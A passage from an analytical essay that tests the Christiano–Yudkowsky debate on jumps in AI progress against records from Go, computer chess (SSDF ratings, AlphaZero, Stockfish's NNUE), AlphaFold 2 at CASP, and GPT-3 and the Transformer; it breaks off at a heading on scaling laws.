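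Earlier Go programs had the same fault. According to an article in the British Go Journal, strong players in 1998 could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones, and Go Intellect, the winner of the 1994 computer championship, lost three games to young players at a 15-stone handicap. Players who understood a program's weaknesses could give it far more stones than its normal strength would suggest. For this reason, the attacks on KataGo do not reduce the jump from 2012 to 2017 by much. The old trend and AlphaGo's ratings both measured success against opponents who were not looking for flaws, and the improvement on that measure was real. The trend in programs' worst results against determined attackers would look different, but nobody has the records needed to plot it.

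Defences have only partly worked. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different kind. Some of these stopped the original attack, but each defended program lost most of its games to new attackers trained specifically against it.

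## Computer chess as a comparison

Christiano's main explanation for AlphaGo was that hardly anyone had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind. Chess offers a test of that explanation because programmers had been improving chess programs for decades when neural networks arrived in both games. If neglect explains the jump in Go, similar techniques should have produced a smaller jump in chess.

In his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 20 September 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict what a graph of chess programs' strength looks like, and whether it jumps noticeably when programs start using neural networks to evaluate positions. Yudkowsky guessed that the line rises a bit faster for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then levels off, then perhaps jumps for DeepMind's programs. He said he had no strong opinion and did not remember anyone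 saying that the chess trend had broken upwards. Christiano didn't know the answer either. The next day he posted the yearly ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), but warned that they ended with an early version of neural evaluation and that a fair test needed a later data point.

### The long climb

SSDF plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them in Elo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a human beginner at about 800 points and the highest human rating on record at 2,882. It dates the first program at beginner level to 1957, based on a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The top SSDF rating passed the top human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. The best programs therefore gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006. They gained 48 points a year from 2006 to 2019, when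 the leading rating was 3,529, so progress continued at much the same rate after programs overtook people.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fitted a straight line to the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. It came when SSDF introduced both faster computers and Rybka 3, a much stronger program that did not use neural networks.

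These ratings are only roughly comparable to human ones. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered its whole scale several times, including by 100 points in 2000 because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with those of humans. A correction of that size shifts the estimated date when programs overtook people by about two years.

Deep Blue ran on custom chips, so it was not on the SSDF list. Its 3½–2½ win over Kasparov corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, but six games are too few to show that it was the stronger player. If it was about Kasparov's equal, ordinary computers took until roughly 2006 to catch up, which would put Deep Blue up to nine years ahead of them. A graph of the best machine at any price would show the bump that Yudkowsky expected. But the bump came from a rich company building special hardware, much as Christiano would say, and the SSDF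 ratings did not level off afterwards.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017, two months after AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, using almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, and overtook Stockfish, a leading open-source program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics complained that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and a fixed minute per move, which prevented it from spending longer on difficult positions.

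Stockfish 8 was already a year old when it lost to AlphaZero. In Computer Chess Index (2026), which has rated successive versions of Stockfish on one ordinary computer, the program gained 32 to 41 points a year from version 8 to version 11, depending on the length of the games. At those rates, AlphaZero was one and a half to two years ahead of trend. Separately, Stockfish's developers put version 11, which was released in January 2020 and still had no neural network, 150 points above version 8. Traditional chess programming had thus made up AlphaZero's lead in about two years, whereas AlphaGo Zero's lead in Go was closer to ten years.

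Yudkowsky had pointed out that DeepMind was aiming for generality and simpler code, not maximum strength at chess, so AlphaZero's result may understate what neural networks could do in a dedicated chess program. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method, helps to address this because volunteers kept improving its chess for years. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), Leela led with 3,591 points, only 15 ahead of Stockfish 13. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a newer version of Leela became the first program above 3,600, with a rating of 3,610.

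Those lists include the later data points that Christiano wanted, and they show no jump, although one does appear when Stockfish is considered alone. The leading SSDF rating rose by 81 points from 2019 to May 2023, or 20 to 25 points a year, about half the earlier rate.

### How NNUE works

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, skipping those that cannot change its choice, and scoring the positions at the end. Until 2020 it calculated each score from chess concepts that experts had written into the program, such as king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which other programmers had first used in shogi.

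A search has to score millions of positions a second, and a large network would slow it down too much. NNUE avoids most of the work by reusing earlier calculations. In its original form, each input stands for a particular piece on a particular square, combined with the position of one side's king. There are about 41,000 such inputs for each side, but at most 30 are switched on at once. The first layer of the network starts from a fixed vector **b** and adds a column of weights **w** for each input that is on:

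**a** = **b** + Σ **w**ᵢ

When an ordinary piece moves, one input switches off and another switches on. The program can then get the new total from the old one:

**a**′ = **a** − **w**(old square) + **w**(new square)

A capture requires one more subtraction, and a king move requires a fresh sum for that side. The remaining layers are tiny, so the network runs on an ordinary processor. Even so, Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched only about half as many positions per second. It still played better because its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the slower search.

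The developers trained the network to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from search results, but the first scores used to train Stockfish's network depended partly on the hand-written chess knowledge that the network would replace.

### How large the jump was

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two test matches between NNUE and the hand-written evaluation. NNUE was 93 Elo points stronger over 60,000 fast games and 89 points stronger over 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first release to include NNUE. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the total gain over version 11 at about 130 points, which includes other improvements made since January.

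The Computer Chess Index ratings can be used to convert the gain into years without counting the effect of faster hardware. In the table, the old trend is the rate of progress from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 11, extended from January 2020. Each entry gives the gain over Stockfish 11 and then the distance from that trend.

| Starting time per player | Old trend | Stockfish 12, September 2020 | Stockfish 14.1, October 2021 | Stockfish 18, January 2026 |
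|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 a year | 168 points, 3.7 years ahead | 290 points, 5.6 years ahead | 395 points, 4.0 years ahead |
| 60 seconds | 32 a year | 105 points, 2.6 years ahead | 196 points, 4.3 years ahead | 244 points, 1.5 years ahead |
| 144 seconds | 41 a year | 90 points, 1.6 years ahead | 166 points, 2.3 years ahead | 225 points, 0.5 years behind |

So NNUE did make a noticeable jump in Stockfish's strength, equal to roughly two to four years of progress on the old trend. After another year of refining the networks, the lead was between two and six years. That figure includes gains from work on the rest of the program, so it probably overstates the networks' contribution. Progress then slowed, and in the longest games Stockfish 18 is slightly below where the old trend would have put it.

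The answer also depends on which years are used to set the trend. In test games at Next Chess Move, the January 2016 version of Stockfish rated 286 points above the January 2013 version, a gain of 95 points a year, all of it with hand-written evaluation. At that rate, Stockfish 12's 130-point gain would have come less than a year early. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, co-author of the rival program Komodo, thought that version 11 would need to run three to four times as fast to equal version 12, or at most two doublings of computing speed.

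On most of these measures, neural networks put chess programs ahead by a few years at most, compared with about ten years in Go. Christiano's theory predicted that the gain would be smaller in chess than in Go. Yudkowsky had committed to so little that the result hardly counts against him. He tentatively guessed that there would be a jump, which was right for Stockfish but not for the SSDF list.

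### Why chess and Go are hard to compare

Part of the difference may come from the Elo scale. As chess programs approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, and even a program that never loses can gain few rating points. A player that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. Go's usual rules make draws impossible, so its ratings have no such limit.

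Stockfish's own tests show the effect. In the 40,000-game match, 61% of games were draws, but NNUE won 83% of the others. Without the draws, its lead would be about 271 points instead of 89. The distortion has since grown. The developers have the programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and count which does better over the pair. Stockfish 12 won about ten times as many pairs as it lost against its predecessor and gained about 130 points. Stockfish 15 won nine times as many as it lost against version 14, but gained only 36 points.

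Yudkowsky also asked what the chess graph would look like if it measured pawn handicaps. Testers now often begin games from openings that favour one side, which works somewhat like a handicap and produces fewer draws, but nobody has such a record going back decades. Compression probably explains much of the slowdown after 2021. It matters less for judging the size of the 2020 jump, because the gains just before NNUE, which set the old trend, were also compressed.

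A more serious difficulty is that the old methods worked much better in chess than in Go. Programmers could write useful rules for judging a chess position, but nobody had managed to do this well for Go. A neural network therefore had more room to improve Go programs, and might have done so even if ten times as many people had been working on them. Christiano could answer that the chess rules were good because of heavy investment, since programmers had tuned them over thousands of experiments. Two games are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the number of people working on each and how much from the games themselves.

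Chess does show how quickly a field with many competitors adopts a new technique. When Stockfish 12 was released, it was roughly as strong as Leela, and Stockfish's developers later trained their networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Other programs have also stayed close to Stockfish in strength. In July 2026, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*, Stockfish 18 led a newly restarted rating list for Chess324, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and two rivals were less than 20 points behind.

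### How long each game took

Yudkowsky predicted that programs would take less and less time to go from first competence at a narrow task to surpassing the best human, as he thought had happened between chess and Go. Christiano replied that programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to best human in both games, though he expected the same progress to take years in later tasks, including mathematics.

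A strong amateur at chess has a rating of about 2,000 to 2,200. A straight line from 800 points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006 passes through that range between 1985 and 1990, so ordinary computers took another 16 to 21 years to surpass the best human. Special-purpose machines reached both levels earlier. Belle, built at Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov fourteen years later.

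Go programs were at 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and had been gaining about one stone a year, so they would have reached 1 dan, where strong amateur play begins, in about 2008 or 2009. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the later date for superhuman play. The climb took seven to nine years, about half as long as in chess. Christiano's "decades" is nearly right for chess but, on his own figures, wrong for Go. Extending the trend of one stone a year back to 1996, twenty years before the match with Lee, puts the best programs around 12 kyu, a weak club player's grade.

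AlphaGo's jump accounts for only part of the difference. On the old trend, programs would have taken until about 2020 or 2021, some twelve years after reaching 1 dan, to match the version that beat Lee. That is still faster than ordinary computers managed in chess, so Yudkowsky was right about which game saw faster progress.

The times for other tasks show no clear trend. AI Impacts (2020) estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at draughts and 49 years at chess, which they mastered later. At StarCraft, they took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. In image recognition, they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, which is a much narrower range than from a beginner at chess to the world champion.

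## AlphaFold 2 and protein structure prediction

Christiano explained the jump in Go by saying that few people had worked on it seriously. That explanation fits the smaller gain in chess but is harder to apply to protein structure prediction, where research groups had competed in a public test since 1994. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 still beat all of them by a huge margin in 2020.

### The problem and the test

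A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA. Measuring its shape, usually by X-raying a crystal of the protein, takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 distinct proteins had measured shapes, while billions had known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

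CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests such predictions every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined or will soon determine, but have not made public. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

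CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted backbone over the measured one and count the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction scores 75 if 40% of its residues are within 1 Å of their measured positions, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that a score around 20 is close to random. At about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 90 the prediction is about as good as a measurement. Experiments have errors too, so even a perfect method would rarely score 100.

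Some targets are much easier than others because someone has already measured the structure of a similar protein, which a program can use as a template. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative among the measured structures.

### From co-evolution to the first AlphaFold

Most recent progress builds on the idea that related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape while their sequences drift apart. If residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, for example, a mutation that puts a bulkier residue at position 12 may do damage unless a smaller one at position 80 makes room for it. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can line up many related sequences, one per row, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment and look for pairs of columns that vary together. Such a correlation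 suggests that the two residues are close in space.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used this method at CASP in 2014 to predict a structure accurately without a template. In 2016 Jinbo Xu showed that deep neural networks could get much more out of the correlations. In *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues measured how often programs were right when they predicted that two residues touch, counting only each program's most confident predictions on the hardest targets. The highest precision achieved by any group rose from 47% in 2016 to above 70% in 2018.

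DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, which followed this line of work. It reduced each alignment to statistics on how strongly every pair of positions varied together. A neural network of the kind used for images turned those statistics into a table of likely distances between residues, and a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted the distances.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

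DeepMind built a new system for its second entry. AlphaFold 2 still starts from an alignment of related sequences, but it keeps the sequences instead of first reducing them to statistics. It searches several databases, one of which holds 2.2 billion sequences, for relatives of the target. It also looks for measured structures of similar proteins to use as templates.

The alignment then goes into a network called the Evoformer, which works on two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, describing how the two relate to each other. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, and each block updates both tables. To pass information from the alignment to the pair table, it adds to the entry for residues *i* and *j* a quantity based on

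Σₛ *a*(*s*, *i*) ⊗ *b*(*s*, *j*)

Here *a*(*s*, *i*) and *b*(*s*, *j*) are lists of numbers that the network computes for the two residues in sequence *s*, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Summing over all the sequences brings out positions that vary together, so this is a learned version of the older co-evolution statistics. The pair table also affects how much weight the network gives to different parts of the alignment. Earlier systems went from alignment to pairs only once, but AlphaFold 2 does so in every block, so partial information about the structure can change how the network processes the sequences.

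The pair table also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. Distances between any three residues must obey the triangle inequality:

*d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*k*, *j*)

If residue *i* is near *k*, and *k* is near *j*, then *i* cannot be far from *j*. The Evoformer therefore updates its representation of each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles that include the pair. This makes consistent predictions easier to learn, but doesn't guarantee that they obey the triangle inequality exactly.

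Next, the structure module converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point. It then moves and rotates the pieces in several steps, ignoring the bonds between neighbouring residues so that it can adjust every part of the protein at once. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects chemical errors in the structure, though Jumper and colleagues found that this did not improve accuracy.

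AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network for four passes in all, which DeepMind calls recycling. The developers read out the predicted structure after every block to see how it developed. Some proteins reached their final form within a few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all of its blocks.

During training, the main measure of error is roughly

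average over *k* and *i* of min(|*x*(*i*, *k*) − *x*\*(*i*, *k*)|, cap)

where *x*(*i*, *k*) is the predicted position of atom *i* as seen from residue *k*, and *x*\*(*i*, *k*) is the true one. A prediction scores well only if the protein looks right from the standpoint of every residue. This also penalises mirror images, which a table of distances cannot tell apart. DeepMind trained the network on structures published by April 2018. It then had the network predict about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions in which the network was most confident, and trained a fresh copy on a mixture of these and the real structures. A training run took 128 cores of Google's neural-network chips about eleven days.

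DeepMind removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy, with no single part explaining the result. The system also relied on sequence databases, two of which consist largely of sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. Leaving out either one lowered GDT_TS by less than a point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points. Accuracy also fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlphaFold 2 therefore depended on decades of public sequencing and structure measurement by other people.

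Most of AlphaFold 2's ideas had precedents too. The attention mechanism came from language models, as did training the network to fill in hidden parts of its input. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each built a network that predicted structure directly from sequence, but neither network could compete with the best conventional methods.

### The scores

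AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best groups' scores on the hardest targets in the last three CASP rounds before 2021. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median score across all targets at 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, where it stayed until the first AlphaFold raised it by more than 10 per cent.

| CASP round | Best median, all targets | Best median, hardest targets |
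|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | about 60 | mostly 30 to 50 |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | at least 66 | just under 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | 87.0 |

On the hardest targets in 2020, the next-best group scored roughly 62, about 25 points behind AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues also compared the entries by the typical distance between predicted and true positions, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, and gave 95% confidence intervals.

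| Median error at CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | Next-best group |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å (0.85 to 1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2 to 1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1 to 4.2) |

About two-thirds of the targets had a prediction above 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96. Some of the apparent failures may not have been real. For one target, the prediction disagreed badly with the published structure, but a later analysis found that the best predictions fitted the raw experimental data better than that structure did.

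CASP's organisers rated the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds. Other groups had also improved. Automatic prediction servers, which had only three days per target, did about as well in 2020 as the best entries had in 2018. The field had therefore caught up with the first AlphaFold in two years, but by then DeepMind was far ahead again.

### How far ahead of trend

The size of the jump depends mainly on whether the 2018 AlphaFold counts as part of the earlier trend. If it does, the best median score on the hardest targets rose from 40 in 2016 to about 59 in 2018, or 9.5 points a year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 78 for 2020. AlphaFold 2 scored 87, only about one year ahead of the trend.

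Extrapolating without the first AlphaFold requires a rate of progress from before 2018. Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the first AlphaFold made about 1.8 times as much progress as an average CASP round between 2012 and 2016. If that ratio applies to its 19-point gain on the hardest targets, an average round gained 10.6 points, or 5.3 a year. At that rate, the top score in 2020 would have been 61, almost exactly what the next-best group scored.

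But AlQuraishi averaged score changes, and the winners' median scores suggest slower progress. If the best group in 2012 scored 30, the bottom of the usual range, the winning score rose by only 2.5 points a year up to 2016.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Predicted for 2020 | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018, first AlphaFold included | 9.5 | 78 | about 1 year |
| AlQuraishi's average round before AlphaFold | 5.3 | 61 | about 5 years |
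| 2012 to 2016, starting from 30 | 2.5 | 50 | about 15 years |

If the first AlphaFold is excluded, the medians for all targets can't be used to calculate how many years early an improvement came. They were flat from 2002 to 2016, so the calculation divides by a rate of zero and any improvement comes out as infinitely early.

A straight line may also be a poor fit for a score that cannot exceed 100. On the hardest targets, the first AlphaFold reduced the shortfall from 100 by about a third, from 60 points to 41, and AlphaFold 2 reduced it by about two-thirds, from 41 to 13. At the first AlphaFold's pace, a reduction as large as AlphaFold 2's would have taken three rounds, or six years. AlphaFold 2 took two years, which puts it four years ahead of even a trend that includes its predecessor.

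The one-year figure is the weakest of these estimates because it comes from a trend with a single interval, which was itself a jump. It is still a fair answer to the narrow question of how far AlphaFold 2 exceeded what DeepMind's own recent progress suggested. The larger figures measure how the field changed after DeepMind entered it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about.

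### How specialists reacted

AlQuraishi's forecasts offer another check, because he made them after seeing the first AlphaFold. In 2018 he expected the median score for all targets to be between 70 and 90 by 2022. He did not expect most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) he recalled hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He assumed this meant a median of about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his forecast. The actual median was 92.4, about eight years ahead of it.

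AlQuraishi had thought the first AlphaFold unusually fast but within the normal range of academic progress. After AlphaFold 2, he wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. Other people were comparing it to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, when a deep neural network first beat conventional methods on a large test called ImageNet. AlQuraishi thought this comparison understated the advance, which he likened to reaching 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

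AlQuraishi had little reason to exaggerate, since he was a competitor and some of his own research had just become obsolete. He noted that AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of single protein chains, given a set of related sequences, but not how several proteins fit together or the process by which a chain folds. He still called the problem solved, because he thought that most of what remained was engineering and that researchers now knew a solution existed.

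The timing of the breakthrough surprised forecasters outside the field more than the breakthrough itself. From early 2019, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031 above 80%, though AlphaFold 2 did not quite meet the question's strict terms.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano made of it

In his commentary of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 had shocked everyone in protein folding, even after the earlier shock of the original AlphaFold. He acknowledged that its pieces had precedents scattered around the field, but thought only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. He also thought it refuted the expectation that somebody else would first have a system 90% as good. Finally, he said that AlphaFold 2, unlike the original AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

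Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people were working on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. He said he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but that even a return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case someone had picked because it worked well.

Yudkowsky was right that AlphaFold 2 was a shock and that no rival was close. The next-best group's median score on the hardest targets was about 71% of AlphaFold 2's, and its typical backbone error was three times as large. The closest precursors in performance were DeepMind's first AlphaFold and the systems from groups that had overtaken it by 2020.

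In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman took Christiano's side, saying that measured progress in software was "not drastically jumpy (like 10 year gains in 1)". AlphaFold 2 comes closer to such a jump than his remark would suggest. If it was five years ahead of trend, DeepMind's two entries made nine years of progress in the four years after 2016, and if it was fifteen years ahead, they made nineteen. But Shulman was talking about game ratings and standard error measures, and he expected progress to be smoothest on measures that large industries use, whereas few companies were paying for better CASP scores.

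It is therefore debatable whether protein structure prediction was a crowded field. It had many teams that had published their methods and tested them against one another for 25 years, and in that respect it was much more like chess than Go. But most were small academic groups, and in 2018 AlQuraishi had criticised drug companies for not investing in the problem. Jumper's paper has 34 authors, nearly all at DeepMind, and few university laboratories could put that many people on one program.

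Computing power was a smaller obstacle. Google was charging customers $8 an hour for eight cores, so an eleven-day run on 128 cores would have cost about $34,000. A well-funded university group could have afforded that, but the many experiments behind the final design must have cost far more. Christiano can therefore say that a large laboratory had entered a field of small ones, as in Go. But about a hundred groups were working on this problem, which makes it harder to be confident that competition prevents jumps. Yudkowsky's point about skill in combining known pieces fits the record better than a simple difference in spending does.

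### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind's advantage in skill soon narrowed. At the CASP meeting in late 2020, it described AlphaFold 2 only in outline, and AlQuraishi complained that the talk had given almost no detail. Baker's laboratory used that outline to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it in July 2021, at the same time as DeepMind's full paper and code. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than everything else that had entered CASP in 2020. Yudkowsky's remark about DeepMind's unique ability, made two months later, therefore needed qualifying, because a strong rival had been able to match most of DeepMind's progress within eight months of learning that it was possible, even though only DeepMind had worked out how to do it first.

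Baker's and Qian Cong's laboratories soon combined the two programs to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins, and found 106 assemblies that nobody had identified before (*Where to From Here?*, 2022).

CASP's next big gain was in predicting how proteins fit together into complexes, where progress had been small in 2020. In the 2022 round, the success rate for the overall shape and contacts of complexes was 90%, up from 31% two years earlier, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. DeepMind did not enter, but most of the groups that did had built AlphaFold-Multimer, its published extension of AlphaFold 2, into their own software. This was another jump by that measure, but many groups made it at once. Some targets remained very hard, and the best prediction for one large protein scored only 24. In the 2024 round, leading groups were still building on AlphaFold and had little room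 left to improve on single proteins.

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. DeepMind at first withheld the code, then released it in November for non-commercial use. By then the startup Chai Discovery had produced a similar system, Chai-1, and a group at MIT had produced another, Boltz-1, both with accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on many tasks. Outside groups had again taken about half a year to nearly match DeepMind's result.

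### Effects on research

Before AlphaFold 2, decades of experiments had produced structures covering 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for nearly all human proteins, and DeepMind put these in a free public database with predictions for several other species. The database later grew to about 200 million structures (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025). In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, whom the committee honoured for designing new proteins.

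Yudkowsky's claim about a threshold of usefulness has good support. X-rays scattered by a crystal provide only part of the information researchers need to reconstruct the protein. They can often fill in the rest by starting from an approximate model, a method called molecular replacement, but the model must be accurate enough. AlphaFold 2's models were accurate enough to solve some crystal structures that experimenters had been unable to solve, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported such cases within a year of the 2020 test. Most earlier predictions had been too inaccurate for many such uses.

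He was less accurate in predicting that AlphaFold 2 would start replacing other methods. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) used data on 530,495 proteins to compare experimental work on those AlphaFold 2 predicted well with work on those it predicted poorly. The number of newly deposited experimental structures rose by 41% where usable predictions covered the whole protein. Good predictions seem to have made experiments easier more often than they made them unnecessary.

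The same study found that follow-up structures of previously studied proteins rose by 64%, and that new work shifted away from less familiar proteins. This also means that the 41% does not measure growth in structural biology as a whole. If a laboratory switches from a protein with a poor prediction to one with a good prediction, the gap between the two groups widens even though the total amount of work stays the same.

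Adoption of AlphaFold 2 has been quick by the standards of laboratory science but has still taken years. Four years after its release, about a fifth of new experimental structures came from work that cited the main AlphaFold papers. Citations measure use only roughly, since researchers may use a tool without citing it or cite it without using it. Innovation Growth Lab cautioned that there was still little robust evidence about how AI tools affect science as a whole.

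### Value and medicines

Christiano's guess about value is harder to check, because DeepMind gives the structures away. If the whole project cost $100 million, which is probably an overestimate, ten times that is $1 billion, or $5 for each structure in the database. Most of those structures will never interest anybody, but if one in a thousand saved a laboratory $5,000 worth of work, the total would reach $1 billion. A return larger than Christiano allowed for is therefore quite plausible, although nobody has measured it.

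In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs $82.5 million upfront, and up to about $2.9 billion more if their joint projects succeeded. These deals suggest that "pretty small" was too low a guess, although they also reflect hopes for systems later than AlphaFold 2. The sums are still tiny next to the trillions of dollars of AI investment that Christiano expected before the critical period.

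The effect on medicine has been slower. According to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a 2024 article in Quanta Magazine, some people in 2020 expected AlphaFold 2 to revolutionise drug development, while others thought little would change. There have been early successes in the laboratory. In 2023, for example, Insilico Medicine reported using an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer, within 30 days of choosing the target. But a new drug usually takes ten years or more from first research to approval, so a programme that began with the structures of 2021 would probably not have finished by the end of 2026, even if everything had gone well.

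Yudkowsky and AlQuraishi could both have expected this delay, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had much affected the real world, and blamed regulation. AlQuraishi predicted little short-term effect on drugs because most of the cost of a drug comes after the early stage at which a protein's structure is useful, when researchers have to learn what the molecule does in a living body. Faster approval would remove the delay Yudkowsky described, but companies would still have to find out which molecules are safe and effective.

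## GPT-3 and the Transformer

AlphaFold 2 took its attention mechanism from language models, which learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020) are language models with almost the same design. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could continue a news story for a few paragraphs. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. It could also translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without separate training for any of these tasks.

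In his commentary of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said that "a whole bunch of stuff" seemed to have clicked at the same time for GPT-3. He also suggested that the key insight in text prediction was the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. A week later he asked Christiano how anyone would measure the progress between the two models, and whether the measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Christiano replied that GPT-3 had cost 100 times as much as GPT-2. He also thought that the LSTM, an older design, lagged behind the Transformer by a factor of only about three if researchers kept making small fixes to it.

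### How the two designs work

Both kinds of network read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every possible next token. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At token *t* it updates the memory *c* by

*c*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) × *c*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

Here *f* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to keep, *g* is new information, and *i* sets how much of it to add. The network computes all three from the current token and its previous state. A name from 500 tokens ago affects the prediction only if the memory still contains it after 500 of these updates.

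The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a separate record of every earlier token in the passage. For each token it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers. Token *i* then collects information from itself and the tokens before it:

Σⱼ *w*(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*), where *w*(*i*, *j*) is proportional to exp(*q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and *d* is the length of each query. In a story about a lighthouse keeper, the query at "he" can match the key at "keeper" hundreds of words earlier, so the information doesn't have to pass through all the words in between.

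During training, an LSTM must process tokens in order, while a Transformer processes a whole passage at once, which suits graphics processors. Comparisons that count only arithmetic operations leave out this advantage.

### The scaling law

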